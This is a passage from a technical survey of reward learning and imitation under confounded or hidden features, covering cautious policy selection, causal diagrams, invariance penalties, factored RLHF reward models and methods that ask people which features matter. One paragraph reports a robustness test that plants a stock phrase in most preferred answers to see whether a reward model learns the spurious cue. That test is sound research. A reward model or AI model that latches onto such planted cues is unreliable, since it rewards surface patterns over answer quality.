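where Q is the value of an action followed by the best choices afterwards. Theirs is the first Bayesian IRL method shown to train from raw pixels. They criticise an earlier method for using only a single estimate of these values, which made the posterior over rewards much too narrow. For a learner with confounded features, that narrowness would hide the very uncertainty it needs to take into account.

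### Acting cautiously

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose the policy that maximises

λ × average performance + (1 − λ) × average performance in the worst cases

The worst cases might be the 5 per cent of candidate rewards under which the policy does worst. The learner optimizes only for the average when λ = 1 and only for the worst cases when λ = 0.

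In the main example, a demonstrator crosses white cells to reach an exit and never enters a red one, so the recording doesn't show how bad red cells are. A policy optimized for the average reward takes a shortcut through them. The cautious policy (λ = 0) avoids red cells if it measures its performance relative to the demonstrator's. If it measures reward alone, it still crosses one red cell, because white cells might be penalized too and the shortcut is quicker.

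The choice of measure matters even more for the courier. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes minimising the worst-case loss over the feasible set. When the learner has to plan in a new environment, this loss is its regret, or how far its policy falls short of the best available one. The table compares this rule with maximising the worst-case reward, assuming the learner considers every way to split the 2.197 into non-negative weights and can choose between routes at random.

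| Rule | Deliveries when the choice is the plain route or three blue tiles | Deliveries when route A is also open |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | 0% | 0% |
| Highest worst-case reward | 75% | 100% |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 25% | 33% |

When only the two new routes are open, a learner that takes the plain one three times in four earns an average of 0.75w_1 + 0.25 × 3w_2. This equals 1.648 however the weight is split, so the learner is protected whichever candidate is correct. If route A is also open, the learner can avoid the uncertainty by taking it, since it is worth 2.197 under every candidate because the demonstrations measured that value.

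Minimising regret favours the tiles because choosing them would lose 2.197 if only the goal mattered, while choosing the plain route would lose 6.592 if only blue mattered. Lazzati and Metelli also use the smallest achievable worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the data are for the task. With route A open, this loss is 1.465, or two thirds of a delivery, so a designer would have reason to collect more data before using the learner.

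Brown and colleagues' rule, applied with the normal posterior and the worst 5 per cent of cases, gives the same deliveries as the middle row when λ = 0. When route A is open, the learner takes it if λ is below about 0.75 and takes the three tiles if λ is higher. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the general pattern, in which a cautious learner imitates the expert where the weights are uncertain and tries to do better than the expert where they are not.

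Caution also makes the learner turn down good opportunities. Suppose a new route delivers two parcels and crosses no blue tiles. Its true reward is 4.394, twice that of route A, but its average reward under the posterior is only 2.197, the same as A's, and as far as the learner knows, it could be much lower. Any degree of caution makes the learner take A and deliver one parcel instead of two. Brown and colleagues warn that ignoring average performance can lead to absurd behaviour, such as a self-driving car that never joins a busy motorway.

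Caution also helps only when the candidate rewards differ in how they rank the options. With enough trips from the courier who has the habit, the posterior concentrates around (0.59, 1.39), where three blue tiles are worth about seven times as much as a delivery. Almost every candidate then assigns more value to the tiles than to the delivery, and even the most cautious learner leaves the parcel undelivered.

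## Using causal assumptions about features and experts

None of the rules for choosing among rewards could correct for the courier's habit, because every reward that fits the habitual trips gives weight to the blue tile. Correcting for it requires an assumption about why the feature and the behaviour occur together. Researchers often state such assumptions as a causal diagram, in which arrows between variables point from cause to effect.

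A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables. Suppose a city lays blue tiles only in streets where many customers live. A courier's choice of street then affects both how many parcels they deliver and how many tiles they cross, so the two correlate although neither causes the other.

A *collider* is a common effect of two or more variables. For example, a parcel arrives late if the courier sets out late or the traffic is heavy. These causes may be unrelated across all trips, but among late parcels, light traffic means the courier set out late. Selecting cases by the value of a collider, or using it as an input to a prediction, therefore creates a correlation between its causes.

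### Comparing experts instead of pooling them

A goal that several experts share should explain each expert's behaviour equally well, whereas a preference that only some of them have should explain some experts' behaviour better than others'. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* bases an IRL method on this idea. Unlike the rank conditions for several experts, the method allows the experts' rewards to differ.

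The paper's diagram labels each recorded step as expert behaviour or not. An unvalued feature such as the blue tile is a collider because its frequency depends on both this label and which expert made the recording. A reward that uses the tile to recognise expert behaviour therefore connects the label to the expert's identity, which is why the learned weight on blue depended on each courier's share of the pooled recordings. The diagram also shows a problem with state-only rewards, because using the next state without the action opens another path between the source of a recording and its label.

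Sources can differ in their environments, their starting states or their experts' preferences, and the researchers concentrate on preferences. In their method, a neural network computes the features, and the researchers add a penalty for each source e to the usual maximum entropy objective:

penalty for e = λ‖μ_e − μ(π)‖²

Here μ_e is the vector of average features in that source's recordings, μ(π) is the learner's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward weights stay fixed at 1 when the penalty is computed, so the network controls how much each feature counts by scaling it up or down. If a feature's average differs between sources, no single policy can match every source, and the network can reduce the penalty by scaling that feature down.

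Suppose the two couriers with different tastes both deliver on 90 per cent of trips. One takes the blue route on four of every five successful trips and the other on half, so they average 0.72 and 0.45 blue tiles per trip. A learner that pools their recordings matches the average, 0.585, which is off by 0.135 for each courier. If the learner instead puts a weight of zero on the tile and ln 4.5, or about 1.50, on the goal, it still delivers on 90 per cent of trips and the penalty falls to zero. A stronger penalty brings the learner closer to these weights.

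This correction needs recordings labelled by source, and the sources have to differ in the unvalued feature. If both couriers take the blue route on four of every five successful trips, the weights (0.59, 1.39) match both of them exactly. The penalty is then zero, and three blue tiles still earn more reward than a delivery.

The experts must also be similarly good at the task. Suppose one courier delivers on 95 per cent of trips and the other, who makes more mistakes, on 75 per cent. No policy matches both delivery rates, so a strong penalty also pushes the weight on the goal towards zero. The researchers rule this case out by assuming that every expert performs the shared task near-optimally, but real demonstrators often differ in skill.

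The researchers also considered fitting the reward to whichever source it explains worst, but rejected this because the learner may overfit to one source's quirks. With the two couriers, it would follow the second, who is harder to predict. It would correctly give the tile no weight, but only because the less predictable courier happens to be the indifferent one.

### How well the invariance penalty works

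In the first experiment, experts crossed a grid from the bottom left corner to the top right by three different paths. One group supplied most of the recordings, but the group sizes are 40, 10 and 1 in the text and 400, 25 and 3 in a figure caption. Ordinary maximum entropy IRL overfitted the recorded paths, and so did a version that penalised large weights. With the invariance penalty, the learned reward accounted for the different paths. In a second grid, five groups moved from left to right along different routes, and IRL with the penalty recovered their shared preference for moving right. The researchers judged these rewards from pictures and did not report a numerical score.

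They then tested simulated robots in five locomotion tasks, with ten demonstrations per task. To vary the demonstrations, they added random noise to the expert's action with a probability of 0.3 at each step. They used the learned reward to train a new policy on a robot with altered physical properties. The table shows the average true reward when they learned the reward with adversarial IRL and then changed the robot's body mass. The smoothness penalty, a standard method, limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change.

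| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The researchers repeated the test with two other adversarial methods, and the invariance penalty gave the highest average in 14 of the 15 combinations. The penalty made no significant difference in the original training environment, where a wrong weight often does no harm.

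These results are good evidence that the penalty helps rewards transfer, but weaker evidence that it removes confounded features. The demonstrations differed by random noise, not by taste or habit, and the experiments did not add an unvalued feature to test whether the learned reward would depend on it. In three of the five tasks in the table, the smoothness penalty, which makes no causal assumption, provided most or all of the improvement. The researchers also chose the strength of the penalty separately for each task, based on which settings performed best. A user who did not know the true reward could not do this, and the researchers call this tuning the method's main limitation.

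An earlier experiment by Ovinnikov and Buhmann shows how much the tuning matters. They applied the same penalty to adversarial imitation in a simple navigation task, in which each expert passed through a different intermediate point on the way to a target. Passing through a particular point is close to a planted habit. Only 16 of their 32 settings with the penalty did better than the corresponding run without it, although they describe its effect as consistently positive. The best penalty strength varied across the whole range they tried, from 0.01 to 10.

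### Separating valued and unvalued factors in preferences

Language-model developers face the same problem when they learn a reward from people's comparisons of answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* divides a model's internal description of an answer into two groups of numbers. The first should hold whatever people's preferences depend on, and the second everything else, such as length and style. The reward uses only the first group. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the second group, while the rest of the network is trained to make those predictions fail. The network must also reconstruct the original description from both groups, so it cannot simply discard information.

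The paper includes a theorem about when the first group captures the right information. It assumes that the description is an invertible mixture of valued and unvalued factors, and that environments differ only in the unvalued ones. The learned factors then carry the same information as the valued factors if three conditions hold:

- The unvalued factors vary enough that any event depending on them has different probabilities in at least two environments.
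- The learned factors have the same distribution in every environment.
- The valued factors contain no more information than is needed to predict the reward, and the learned factors contain enough to predict it.

Under the first condition, if the learned factors depended on an unvalued factor, their distribution would differ between some pair of environments. That would violate the second condition, so the learned factors must depend only on the valued factors. They also can't merge two different values of those factors, because under the third condition the valued factors contain nothing superfluous.

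The first condition fails if every environment shares the confound, just as the penalty failed for two couriers with the same habit. The theorem also requires the second condition, but training uses no environment labels, so nothing in it directly enforces that condition. If long answers usually win in the training data, length helps predict preferences, so making the second predictor fail pushes length out of the group it belongs in.

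The measurements are more encouraging than this gap would suggest. The researchers grouped correct answers to mathematics problems by length and measured how much the average reward varied between groups. On a normalised scale, the standard deviation was 0.03 with the factored model and 0.14 with an unfactored version. Two methods designed to remove a known bias, both set to target length, scored 0.12 and 0.09.

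A model could achieve this by ignoring the answer entirely, so the researchers also edited only the final result of each solution. Changing a correct result to a wrong one lowered the factored model's reward in 86.1 per cent of cases, compared with 65.0 per cent for a standard reward model. A language model trained with the factored reward answered 74.0 per cent of problems correctly on the two main mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.8 per cent for one trained with the standard reward.

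In another test, the researchers planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 80 per cent of preferred answers and 20 per cent of rejected ones. They then tested the models on data where the phrase was equally common in both. The standard model's accuracy fell from 70.6 to 59.2 per cent, but the factored model's fell only from 72.3 to 70.6 per cent. However, the training data included many exceptions to the planted pattern, which were evidence against relying on the phrase. The test does not show what the factored model would have done if the phrase had appeared in every preferred answer and no rejected one.

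### Causes that the recording leaves out

So far the learner has recorded features that the expert did not value. It may also miss something the expert responded to. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) give the example of drones filming a highway from above. A driver watches the tail lights of the car in front, but the drones cannot see them. The front car brakes half the time. The driver accelerates when it isn't braking, holds back when it is, and always ends up at a good distance, which earns a reward of 1.

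In the footage, the driver accelerates half the time for no visible reason. A clone trained on it learns to accelerate at random, so it is right only half the time and earns an average of 0.5.

IRL does no better. To choose a policy, the learner has to estimate what would happen if it accelerated or held back. In the footage, both actions always led to a good distance, so it concludes that either is always safe. It may then accelerate every time, expecting a reward of 1 but earning 0.5. More footage would only make the learner more confident, because the driver never accelerates towards a braking car. The problem here is an unrecorded cause, unlike in the brake-light case, where a recorded effect of braking misled the clone.

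Recording the other traffic may not help. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of the example in which the driver responds to a car horn. The drones record the speeds and positions of surrounding cars, which depend on both the horn and the wind, but they record neither of those. With the numbers used in the example, the recorded traffic alone is useless for guessing whether a horn sounded. The driver still earns 1, but no policy that uses only the recorded traffic can average more than 0.5.

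### When copying still works

A causal diagram can show whether a hidden cause will do this kind of damage. The correlation between the driver's action and the reward comes partly from a *backdoor path*, a path between them that begins with an arrow pointing into the action:

action ← tail lights → reward

The learner can block such a path by using a variable on it as an input, unless that variable is a collider. A collider already blocks the path, and using it as an input opens the path. If its inputs block every backdoor path, the learner can earn the same average reward as the expert by taking each action as often as the expert does given those inputs, without knowing what the reward is. On the highway, only the tail lights could block the path, and the drones do not record them.

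The learner checks each action in a series, assuming that its own policy will choose all the later ones. An action passes if its inputs block the backdoor paths, or if it no longer affects the reward once the later actions follow the policy. The learner can therefore match the expert even when it can't copy an early action correctly, provided a later action makes up for it.

Because of the collider rule, extra inputs can make a learner perform worse. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' diagrams, a recorded variable W has two causes: a hidden influence on the expert's second action, and a recorded variable Z that also affects the reward. A learner that chooses the second action using W alone opens a path from the action to the reward and may do worse than the expert. The path stays closed if the learner uses Z alone.

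Bareinboim and colleagues generated 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams and measured the average gap between clone and expert to see how much the choice of inputs matters. In the three diagrams where copying could work, inputs chosen by the backdoor rule gave gaps of 0.04 or 0.05 per cent. Using every recorded variable gave gaps of up to 0.26 per cent, and using only the recorded direct causes of each action gave gaps of up to 0.27 per cent. The backdoor rule was the only method that worked in all three. But even the worst average gap was small, so hidden causes did little harm in most of these random models, unlike in the highway examples, which show how bad the problem can be.

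In the fourth diagram, no choice of inputs satisfies the rule. If the learner may use everything recorded before each action, this means the diagram and the recordings can't guarantee that a clone will match the expert. For any clone, there is some model consistent with the diagram in which it does not match the expert, though it may still match in the actual environment.

### The game against a worst-case reward

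A clone that satisfies the backdoor rule also copies the expert's mistakes. To do better, the learner has to know something about the reward. Ruan and colleagues and Bareinboim and colleagues both use the game behind adversarial imitation, in which an opponent chooses a reward to widen the expert's lead and the learner chooses a policy to close it. Here the opponent may choose only from a family of rewards that fit what the learner knows:

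ν = min over π of max over R of (expert's average reward − policy's average reward)

If ν is zero, the learner does at least as well as the expert under every reward in the family. If ν is negative, it does better.

Suppose there are no hidden causes, accelerating always gives an outcome of 1, and holding back always gives 0. The driver accelerates 90 per cent of the time and holds back by mistake otherwise. If the opponent can choose whether an outcome of 1 is good or bad, the learner's safest choice is to copy the driver and accelerate 90 per cent of the time. If the learner is told that 1 is good, it should always accelerate, which earns it 0.1 more than the driver on average if that outcome has a reward of 1.

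Playing this game is harder than copying, because the learner has to predict the results of policies that the expert never followed. For a single decision, the probability of outcome y under a policy π is

P_π(y) = Σ P(y|x,z) π(x|z) P(z)

where x is the action, z is the set of inputs, and the sum runs over both. The learner can estimate the first and last terms from the recordings. The formula is valid if z blocks every backdoor path. On the highway, the learner applied it without any inputs, which is why it wrongly predicted that always accelerating would be safe.

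For a series of decisions, the researchers require a minimal set of inputs, from which nothing can be removed without breaking the backdoor rule. In one diagram with two actions, a learner can copy the expert while using a recorded variable it doesn't need for the first action. The recordings determine what other policies would achieve if the learner drops this variable, but not if it keeps it.

The learner can sometimes play the game even when a backdoor path stays open. Suppose a hidden cause affects both the action and the reward, but the action affects the reward only through something recorded, such as the car's resulting speed. The learner can then use front-door adjustment, which estimates how the action changes the speed, separately estimates how the speed relates to the reward, and combines the two. Ruan and colleagues also give an algorithm that searches for every set of inputs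 that allows a calculation of this kind.

They tested the approach on speeds and accelerations from drone recordings of German highways, using a reward they designed. Ordinary cloning and IRL both performed worse than the expert. Causal cloning matched the expert, and causal IRL, which also used the fact that the reward always moved in one direction as its inputs increased, did best. To choose the car's speed, the causal methods used only the speed of the car in front and ignored the car's own earlier accelerations, which were also in the data.

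### What the user has to know

To draw the diagram, a user has to list the relevant variables, decide which ones affect which, and mark every pair that may share an unrecorded cause. The user doesn't need to know how strong each effect is. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than putting one in, because it rules out an influence completely.

Recordings often cannot confirm these claims. Suppose the driver in the footage accelerates half the time and always ends at a good distance. The footage would look the same if every action were safe and the front car's braking made no difference. The user has to know that drivers respond to tail lights and that a drone overhead can't see the lights.

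The user also has to know which variables the reward depends on, but not how it depends on them. In the courier example, this is most of what the learner was supposed to work out. If the diagram has arrows to the reward from both the goal and the blue tile, the learner can match the courier in the original streets, but the two weights remain as ambiguous as before. If the only arrow is from the goal, the user has already told the learner that the courier doesn't value the blue tile.

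When the inputs cannot block every path, a user may still be able to exploit other structure in the data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of an airline whose prices and sales both rise during holidays. A learner without data on the holidays may estimate that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs can be used to estimate the real effect because they affect sales only by changing prices. Economists call such a variable an instrument.

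Shao studies imitation of experts who can see part of what the recording omits. The learner uses the trajectory's history to recover some of this information and corrects for hidden noise that affects both actions and outcomes. This method outperformed earlier ones in simulated ticket pricing and robot control. It might also help with drone recordings of highway driving. A braking car slows down soon after its tail lights come on, and a drone can record the car's speed, so the most recent frames would contain part of what the driver knew.

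## Asking people which features matter

In the delivery example, the trips along routes A and B show only that w_1 + w_2 = 2.197. The courier could settle the individual weights with one sentence, by saying that blue tiles don't matter. Then w_2 would be zero and w_1 would have to be 2.197.

The same sentence also corrects for a habit. Maximum entropy IRL inferred weights of (0.59, 1.39) from the courier who habitually crosses blue tiles. A learner that knows to ignore the tiles would infer about (1.50, 0), which still predicts a delivery on 90 per cent of trips.

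Knowing which features matter is useful because it rules out many rewards at once. The simulated people in Hwang and colleagues' mug task have 242 possible preferences. If the robot is told that only the laptop matters to someone, two preferences remain, for being near it or far from it, and one clear demonstration can distinguish them. Abbeel and Ng's bound for feature matching also falls if the learner is told which features matter. The earlier calculation gave about 100,000 demonstrations for 64 features, and the same formula gives about 6,600 for six.

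Ignoring a feature that people value is a worse mistake than keeping one that nobody values. As Haug and colleagues' teaching risk implies, ignoring an unvalued feature does no harm, but ignoring a valued one can ruin the learner's performance. Keeping an unnecessary feature only leaves the learner with an ambiguity it already had.

De Haan and colleagues asked experts which action they would take, and Christiano suggested that experts inspect the learned rule. Other researchers ask people directly which features matter, or infer this from an instruction, a stated reason or where someone looks.

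### Turning an instruction into a mask

Masked IRL, the method that Hwang and colleagues propose, learns from demonstrations paired with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". It works in three steps:

1. A language model (GPT-4o) reads the instruction and a description of the state. It marks each component j of the state as relevant, m_j = 1, or irrelevant, m_j = 0.
2. During training, the learner adds a random number between 0 and 1 to one irrelevant component at a time and measures how much the reward changes.
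3. The learner adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations probable, as in maximum entropy IRL, while keeping those changes small.

In symbols, the learner minimises

IRL loss + λ × average of Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r(s^(j), ℓ) − r(s, ℓ)|

Here ℓ is the instruction, s^(j) is the state s with noise added to component j, and the average runs over the demonstrations. The factor (1 − m_j) removes the penalty for relevant components, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for the others. A single neural network takes the instruction as one of its inputs and learns the rewards for all preferences.

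In the delivery example, adding noise to the number of blue tiles changes the reward by 0.5|w_2| on average, so the penalty is an L1 penalty on the tile's weight alone. An ordinary L1 penalty could not distinguish the goal from the tile, but with this one, any λ above zero gives the weights (2.197, 0), which fit the courier's trips as well as before.

With the habitual courier, the learner can't ignore the tile without predicting trips less accurately, because it would miss the habit. If each trip counts as one state and both losses are averages per trip, λ must be at least 0.54 to reduce the weight on blue to zero.

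Hwang and colleagues tested the method with a simulated robot arm that hands over a mug. The state has 19 components, but for an instruction about the laptop, only the positions of the gripper and the laptop matter. They trained the reward function on 40 preferences and fine-tuned it on 30 others, with 10 demonstrations for each. They then measured how often it gave the higher reward to the better of two new trajectories, with the objects in new positions.

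The main comparison method gives the network the instruction as an input but has no mask. Masked IRL did up to 15 per cent better and needed up to 4.7 times less data. Setting the components marked irrelevant to zero also worked well when the masks were correct, but did poorly with masks from the language model. If a mask wrongly removes a component, the network can never use it, whereas with a penalty the network can still learn from the demonstrations that the component matters.

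People often give vaguer instructions, such as "Stay away" or just "Table". For these, a second language model (GPT-5) compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and proposes what the person meant. Its proposals included the right meaning 76.4 per cent of the time. The table shows how good the resulting masks were.

| Instruction | Components marked relevant that were relevant | Relevant components marked relevant |
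|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.9% | 100.0% |
| Ambiguous | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 70.5% | 88.2% |

With clear instructions, the model never discarded a relevant component, and its only errors were the safer kind, keeping irrelevant ones. Clarifying a vague instruction removed many irrelevant components but also slightly increased the number of relevant ones discarded. The clarification also depends on the demonstration, so it can bring back the original ambiguity. If avoiding the laptop also took the mug away from the table, "Stay away" could refer to the laptop or the table. In such cases, the model is instructed to return every plausible meaning, and the learner trains on all of them.

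They also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot from two experts, who moved the arm by hand to express 50 preferences. They used each learned reward to select a trajectory and measured how far it fell short of the best one available. Compared with using no masks, the average shortfall was 44.8 per cent smaller with masks from GPT-4o and 59.4 per cent smaller with perfect masks. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the worst failures came from policies that found behaviour unlike anything in the recordings. This test could not reveal such failures, because the robot chose from a fixed set of recorded trajectories.

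### Giving a reason with each preference

A person who compares two trajectories can also explain their choice. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues found that rewards in the tasks with two cubes often followed colour instead of size. They added the reason "cube is larger" to each comparison in these tasks. Their method, ReCouPLe, uses the reason to split the reward into a part that should explain the preference and a part that should not.

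A language model that the researchers do not retrain turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A neural network, which they do train, turns each trajectory into a vector φ of the same length, and the trajectory's reward is φ·θ. ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

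The reward splits in the same way, into φ_reason·θ and φ_rest·θ. Training fits the reason's part to predict the preference by itself, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The stricter version of the method also penalises any difference in the remainder between the two trajectories. A looser version only requires the reason's part to differ by more than the remainder does. A third term in the loss limits the reason's share of the total reward, so the network can't attribute the whole reward to the reason.

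The table shows how often each learned reward ranked trajectories correctly after the researchers swapped the cubes' colours. Every model except the first trained on picking and placing together.

| Training | Picking | Placing |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons, one task at a time | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| No reasons | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| ReCouPLe, loose version | 63.3% | 80.7% |
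| ReCouPLe, strict version, reasons for a quarter of comparisons | 78.3% | 94.0% |

A few hundred reasons improved accuracy more than extra comparisons without reasons did. Accuracy on picking was 69.3 per cent with 2,000 comparisons per task and no reasons, but 78.3 per cent with 1,000 comparisons when a quarter of them had reasons. Reasons also made additional comparisons more useful, raising accuracy to 91.3 per cent with 2,000 comparisons. When the models learned from camera images of picking and pushing, the strict version raised accuracy on picking from 16.7 to 70.7 per cent.

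The advantage was less consistent when the researchers trained on four tasks from numerical states. The strict version was better on picking (77.3 against 70.7 per cent) but worse on pulling (86.0 against 90.7). The loose version did better than the strict one in another set of tasks, where the reasons varied and background colour was the misleading feature.

A reason can only help if the learner connects its words to the right measurement. ReCouPLe's trajectory network has to learn what "larger" looks like. With the picking task alone, it could represent colour along the direction for "cube is larger" and still explain every comparison. But each set of comparisons with reasons also included a task in which the larger cube had the other colour, so only size fitted the reason in both tasks. The models without reasons also had this contrast but made less use of it, which suggests that the reasons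 and the contrast both mattered. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues did not test whether a reason would be enough when colour and size always coincide.

Masked IRL avoids this difficulty by giving GPT-4o a description of what each state component measures. Someone must first label the components, which is easy for a gripper's position but not for the pixels of a camera image.

### Asking about features that vary

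*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses the opposite error, in which the learner gives too little weight to a feature the person values. Someone concentrating on keeping a mug upright may carry it past a laptop at varying distances, even though they care about the laptop. The robot may then conclude that the distance doesn't matter.

Their model of the person gives each feature its own level of attention, β_i:

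P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β_i w_i φ_i(τ))

Only the product β_i w_i affects the demonstrations. A feature that the person values but neglects, with β_i near zero, therefore looks the same as one with no weight. The method, ambiguity-sensitive querying, looks for such features and asks about them:

1. Measure how much each feature's total varies between demonstrations.
2. Compare this variation with that of simulated agents, some of which optimise the feature while others ignore it.
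3. Find the set of neglected features that best explains the variation.
4. Tell the person which features these are and ask for more demonstrations that focus on them.
5. Fit one set of reward weights to all the demonstrations, assuming high attention to the named features in the new ones and to the other features in the original ones.

In simulation, a robot arm carried coffee past a laptop and a person. Ten initial demonstrations neglected one or two of four valued features, and the robot could then request up to five more demonstrations. When one feature was missing, asking about the features the method identified led to better reward functions than asking about random ones. The results were nearly as good as when the robot asked about the features the simulated person had neglected. With two features missing, the advantage over random questions remained but varied with which pair was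 missing.

The researchers also recruited 12 people to guide a real robot arm by hand. They told everyone to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each participant gave demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. The researchers combined these demonstrations with a fixed initial set. They then measured the change in the normalised true reward of the trajectories the robot chose.

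Adding demonstrations raised the reward by 0.021 when the robot had explained what information it needed. It lowered the reward slightly in the other two conditions, by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot.

Most of this benefit seems to come from how the learner used the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues gave every feature equal attention in the model, the reward fell by 0.017 even with explanations. When they assumed in all three conditions that people had focused on the neglected feature, the conditions no longer differed by a statistically significant amount. The learner has good reason to assume this after an explanation, but less reason when people have only watched the robot, because they often misidentified the problem. The robot's explanation always named the right feature, however, so Merker and colleagues did not test what happens when the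 variance check is wrong.

Participants also interpreted the request differently. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some showed it a safe working distance and others moved as far away as they could. The explanations did not significantly reduce participants' workload, and as many participants preferred watching the robot as preferred an explanation.

### Steady features that nobody values

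A confounded feature can easily pass this variance check even if the person doesn't care about it. In the delivery example, the goal and the blue tile have the same total on every trip, so both have a variance of 0.09. Suppose the simulated agents optimise the goal, the tile, both or neither. Both agents that optimise the tile usually take route A, so their tile counts vary little. The same is true of only one of the two agents that ignore the tile.

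A low variance is therefore twice as likely if the courier is optimising the tile. If the method considers both explanations equally likely at the start, it concludes that the courier is optimising both features. It then asks no questions, so the tile still counts towards the reward. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the features' variances as independent, although features are often correlated.

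The stricter a habit is, the less likely the robot is to ask about it. The courier who takes the blue route on four of every five successful trips has a variance of 0.20 in blue tiles. This is not far below the 0.25 of a courier who pursues the goal and ignores the tiles, so the robot might ask about the habit. If the courier took the blue route on 19 of every 20 successful trips, the variance would fall to 0.12, and the habit would look much more like a goal.

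Asking for more demonstrations could strengthen the mistake. Merker and colleagues assume in their simulations that people who are asked only about irrelevant features repeat their original behaviour. If the courier does this after a question about blue tiles, the learner treats the habit as a deliberate answer. With attention levels of 1 for the features the learner infers the courier attended to and 0 for the others, the learned weights are (1.50, 1.64). Before the question, the weight on blue was 1.39.

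The method guards against unvalued features mainly with a filter that runs before the variance check. A language model (GPT-5.2) reads the task and judges whether a "typical human" would consider each feature necessary. In a simulation with four irrelevant objects on the table, including an apple and a fork, the filter let the robot focus on the features that mattered. A future version could also first ask people whether an uncertain feature matters, as Merker and colleagues suggest, and that question would be enough in the courier example.

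### Teaching new features

A person can't tell a robot that a feature matters if the robot can't represent it. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) let people teach features before they teach the reward. To teach "close to the laptop", a person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it steadily away, a movement called a feature trace. A neural network then learns to output a number that falls along every trace, from the same high value to the same low one.

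Traces give a lot of information for little effort because every pair of states in a trace is a comparison. A trace with 31 states, the average length in one experiment, gives 465 pairs. Four traces were enough to teach a good feature for distance from the table or for distance from the laptop. In an online study, 12 people with technical backgrounds each gave ten traces per feature in a simulator, and the features they taught were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones.

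Bobu and colleagues then compared rewards built on taught features with rewards that a neural network learned directly from demonstrations. They gave one of the known features a true weight of zero to test whether the learner would ignore it. The rewards built on taught features were closer to the true reward across the robot's range of movement.

But traces can be confounded too. The network's full input consisted of the positions of the robot's joints and of the objects, plus the rotation of the robot's hand. Spurious correlations in this input made features hard to learn, so the researchers trained on positions alone or on the rotation alone. To make that choice, someone again had to know which inputs were relevant. The cup beside the laptop in Ngui and colleagues' experiment confounded traces in a similar way.

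Ngui and colleagues also designed a way for people to show that a feature doesn't matter. Their robot had to avoid a laptop when carrying an open cup but not when carrying a closed one. For the closed cup, they added traces marked "no preference", along which the feature's value should stay constant. Two of their models then had almost no error for the closed cup. The older method could not detect whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for both cups. The researchers made all these traces themselves and have not yet tested the approach with users.

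When a learner lacks several features, a teacher has to decide which to teach first. Haug and colleagues propose teaching the one that lowers the teaching risk most. If a courier values deliveries and signatures equally, a learner that sees neither has a risk of 1. Teaching it either feature lowers the risk to 0.71, while teaching it about blue tiles leaves the risk unchanged.

In 100 simulated grids with 70 teachable features, this rule did much better than choosing features at random. It did almost as well as a rule that simulated the learner's performance with each possible feature, and it ran far faster. However, the teacher needs to know the true reward weights to calculate the risk. The calculation also leaves out unvalued features that the learner can already see, so a teacher could not use it to detect that the learner may confuse the blue tile with the goal.

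### Following a person's gaze

People may reveal which features matter without answering any questions. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where experts looked while playing Atari games and driving in a simulator. They trained a behavioural clone with an extra penalty that pushed its image-processing network to be most active where the expert looked. The clone doesn't need an eye tracker after training.

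In 15 games that displayed the player's previous action on screen as a misleading cue, using gaze data improved scores over ordinary cloning by an average of 27.1 per cent, compared with 17.9 per cent for the best competing method. In the driving simulator, the gain was 8.2 per cent on routes from the training data and 8.5 per cent on new ones. In the two games where the researchers varied the amount of gaze data, the method still worked reasonably well with a fifth of the data.

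Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume in their theoretical argument that misleading features don't affect where the expert looks. They accept that this assumption sometimes fails because experts get distracted. Their method also doesn't address confusion over time, as when a clone repeats its last action. Gaze is also limited for reward learning because it indicates a place, not a property. A person choosing the larger cube looks at that cube whether its size or its colour matters to them.

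### When the answer is wrong

A learner often cannot tell from demonstrations that someone has given the wrong answer. If the courier mistakenly says that only blue tiles matter, the learner adopts the weights (0, 2.197), which predict every trip along A and B as well as the true weights do. The habitual courier's trips do conflict with the statement that blue tiles don't matter, but they would conflict in the same way if the courier enjoyed blue tiles and had misreported it.

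Asking again helps if the errors in the answers are independent. Suppose the goal and the tile are equally likely to be what matters, and each answer is right 90 per cent of the time. Three independent answers that all favour the goal would make it 99.9 per cent probable that the goal is what matters. But if people misdescribe their motives in the same way each time, perhaps by giving the reason that sounds most sensible, repeated answers add little. A learner that pools demonstrations from several experts has the same problem when the experts share a habit.

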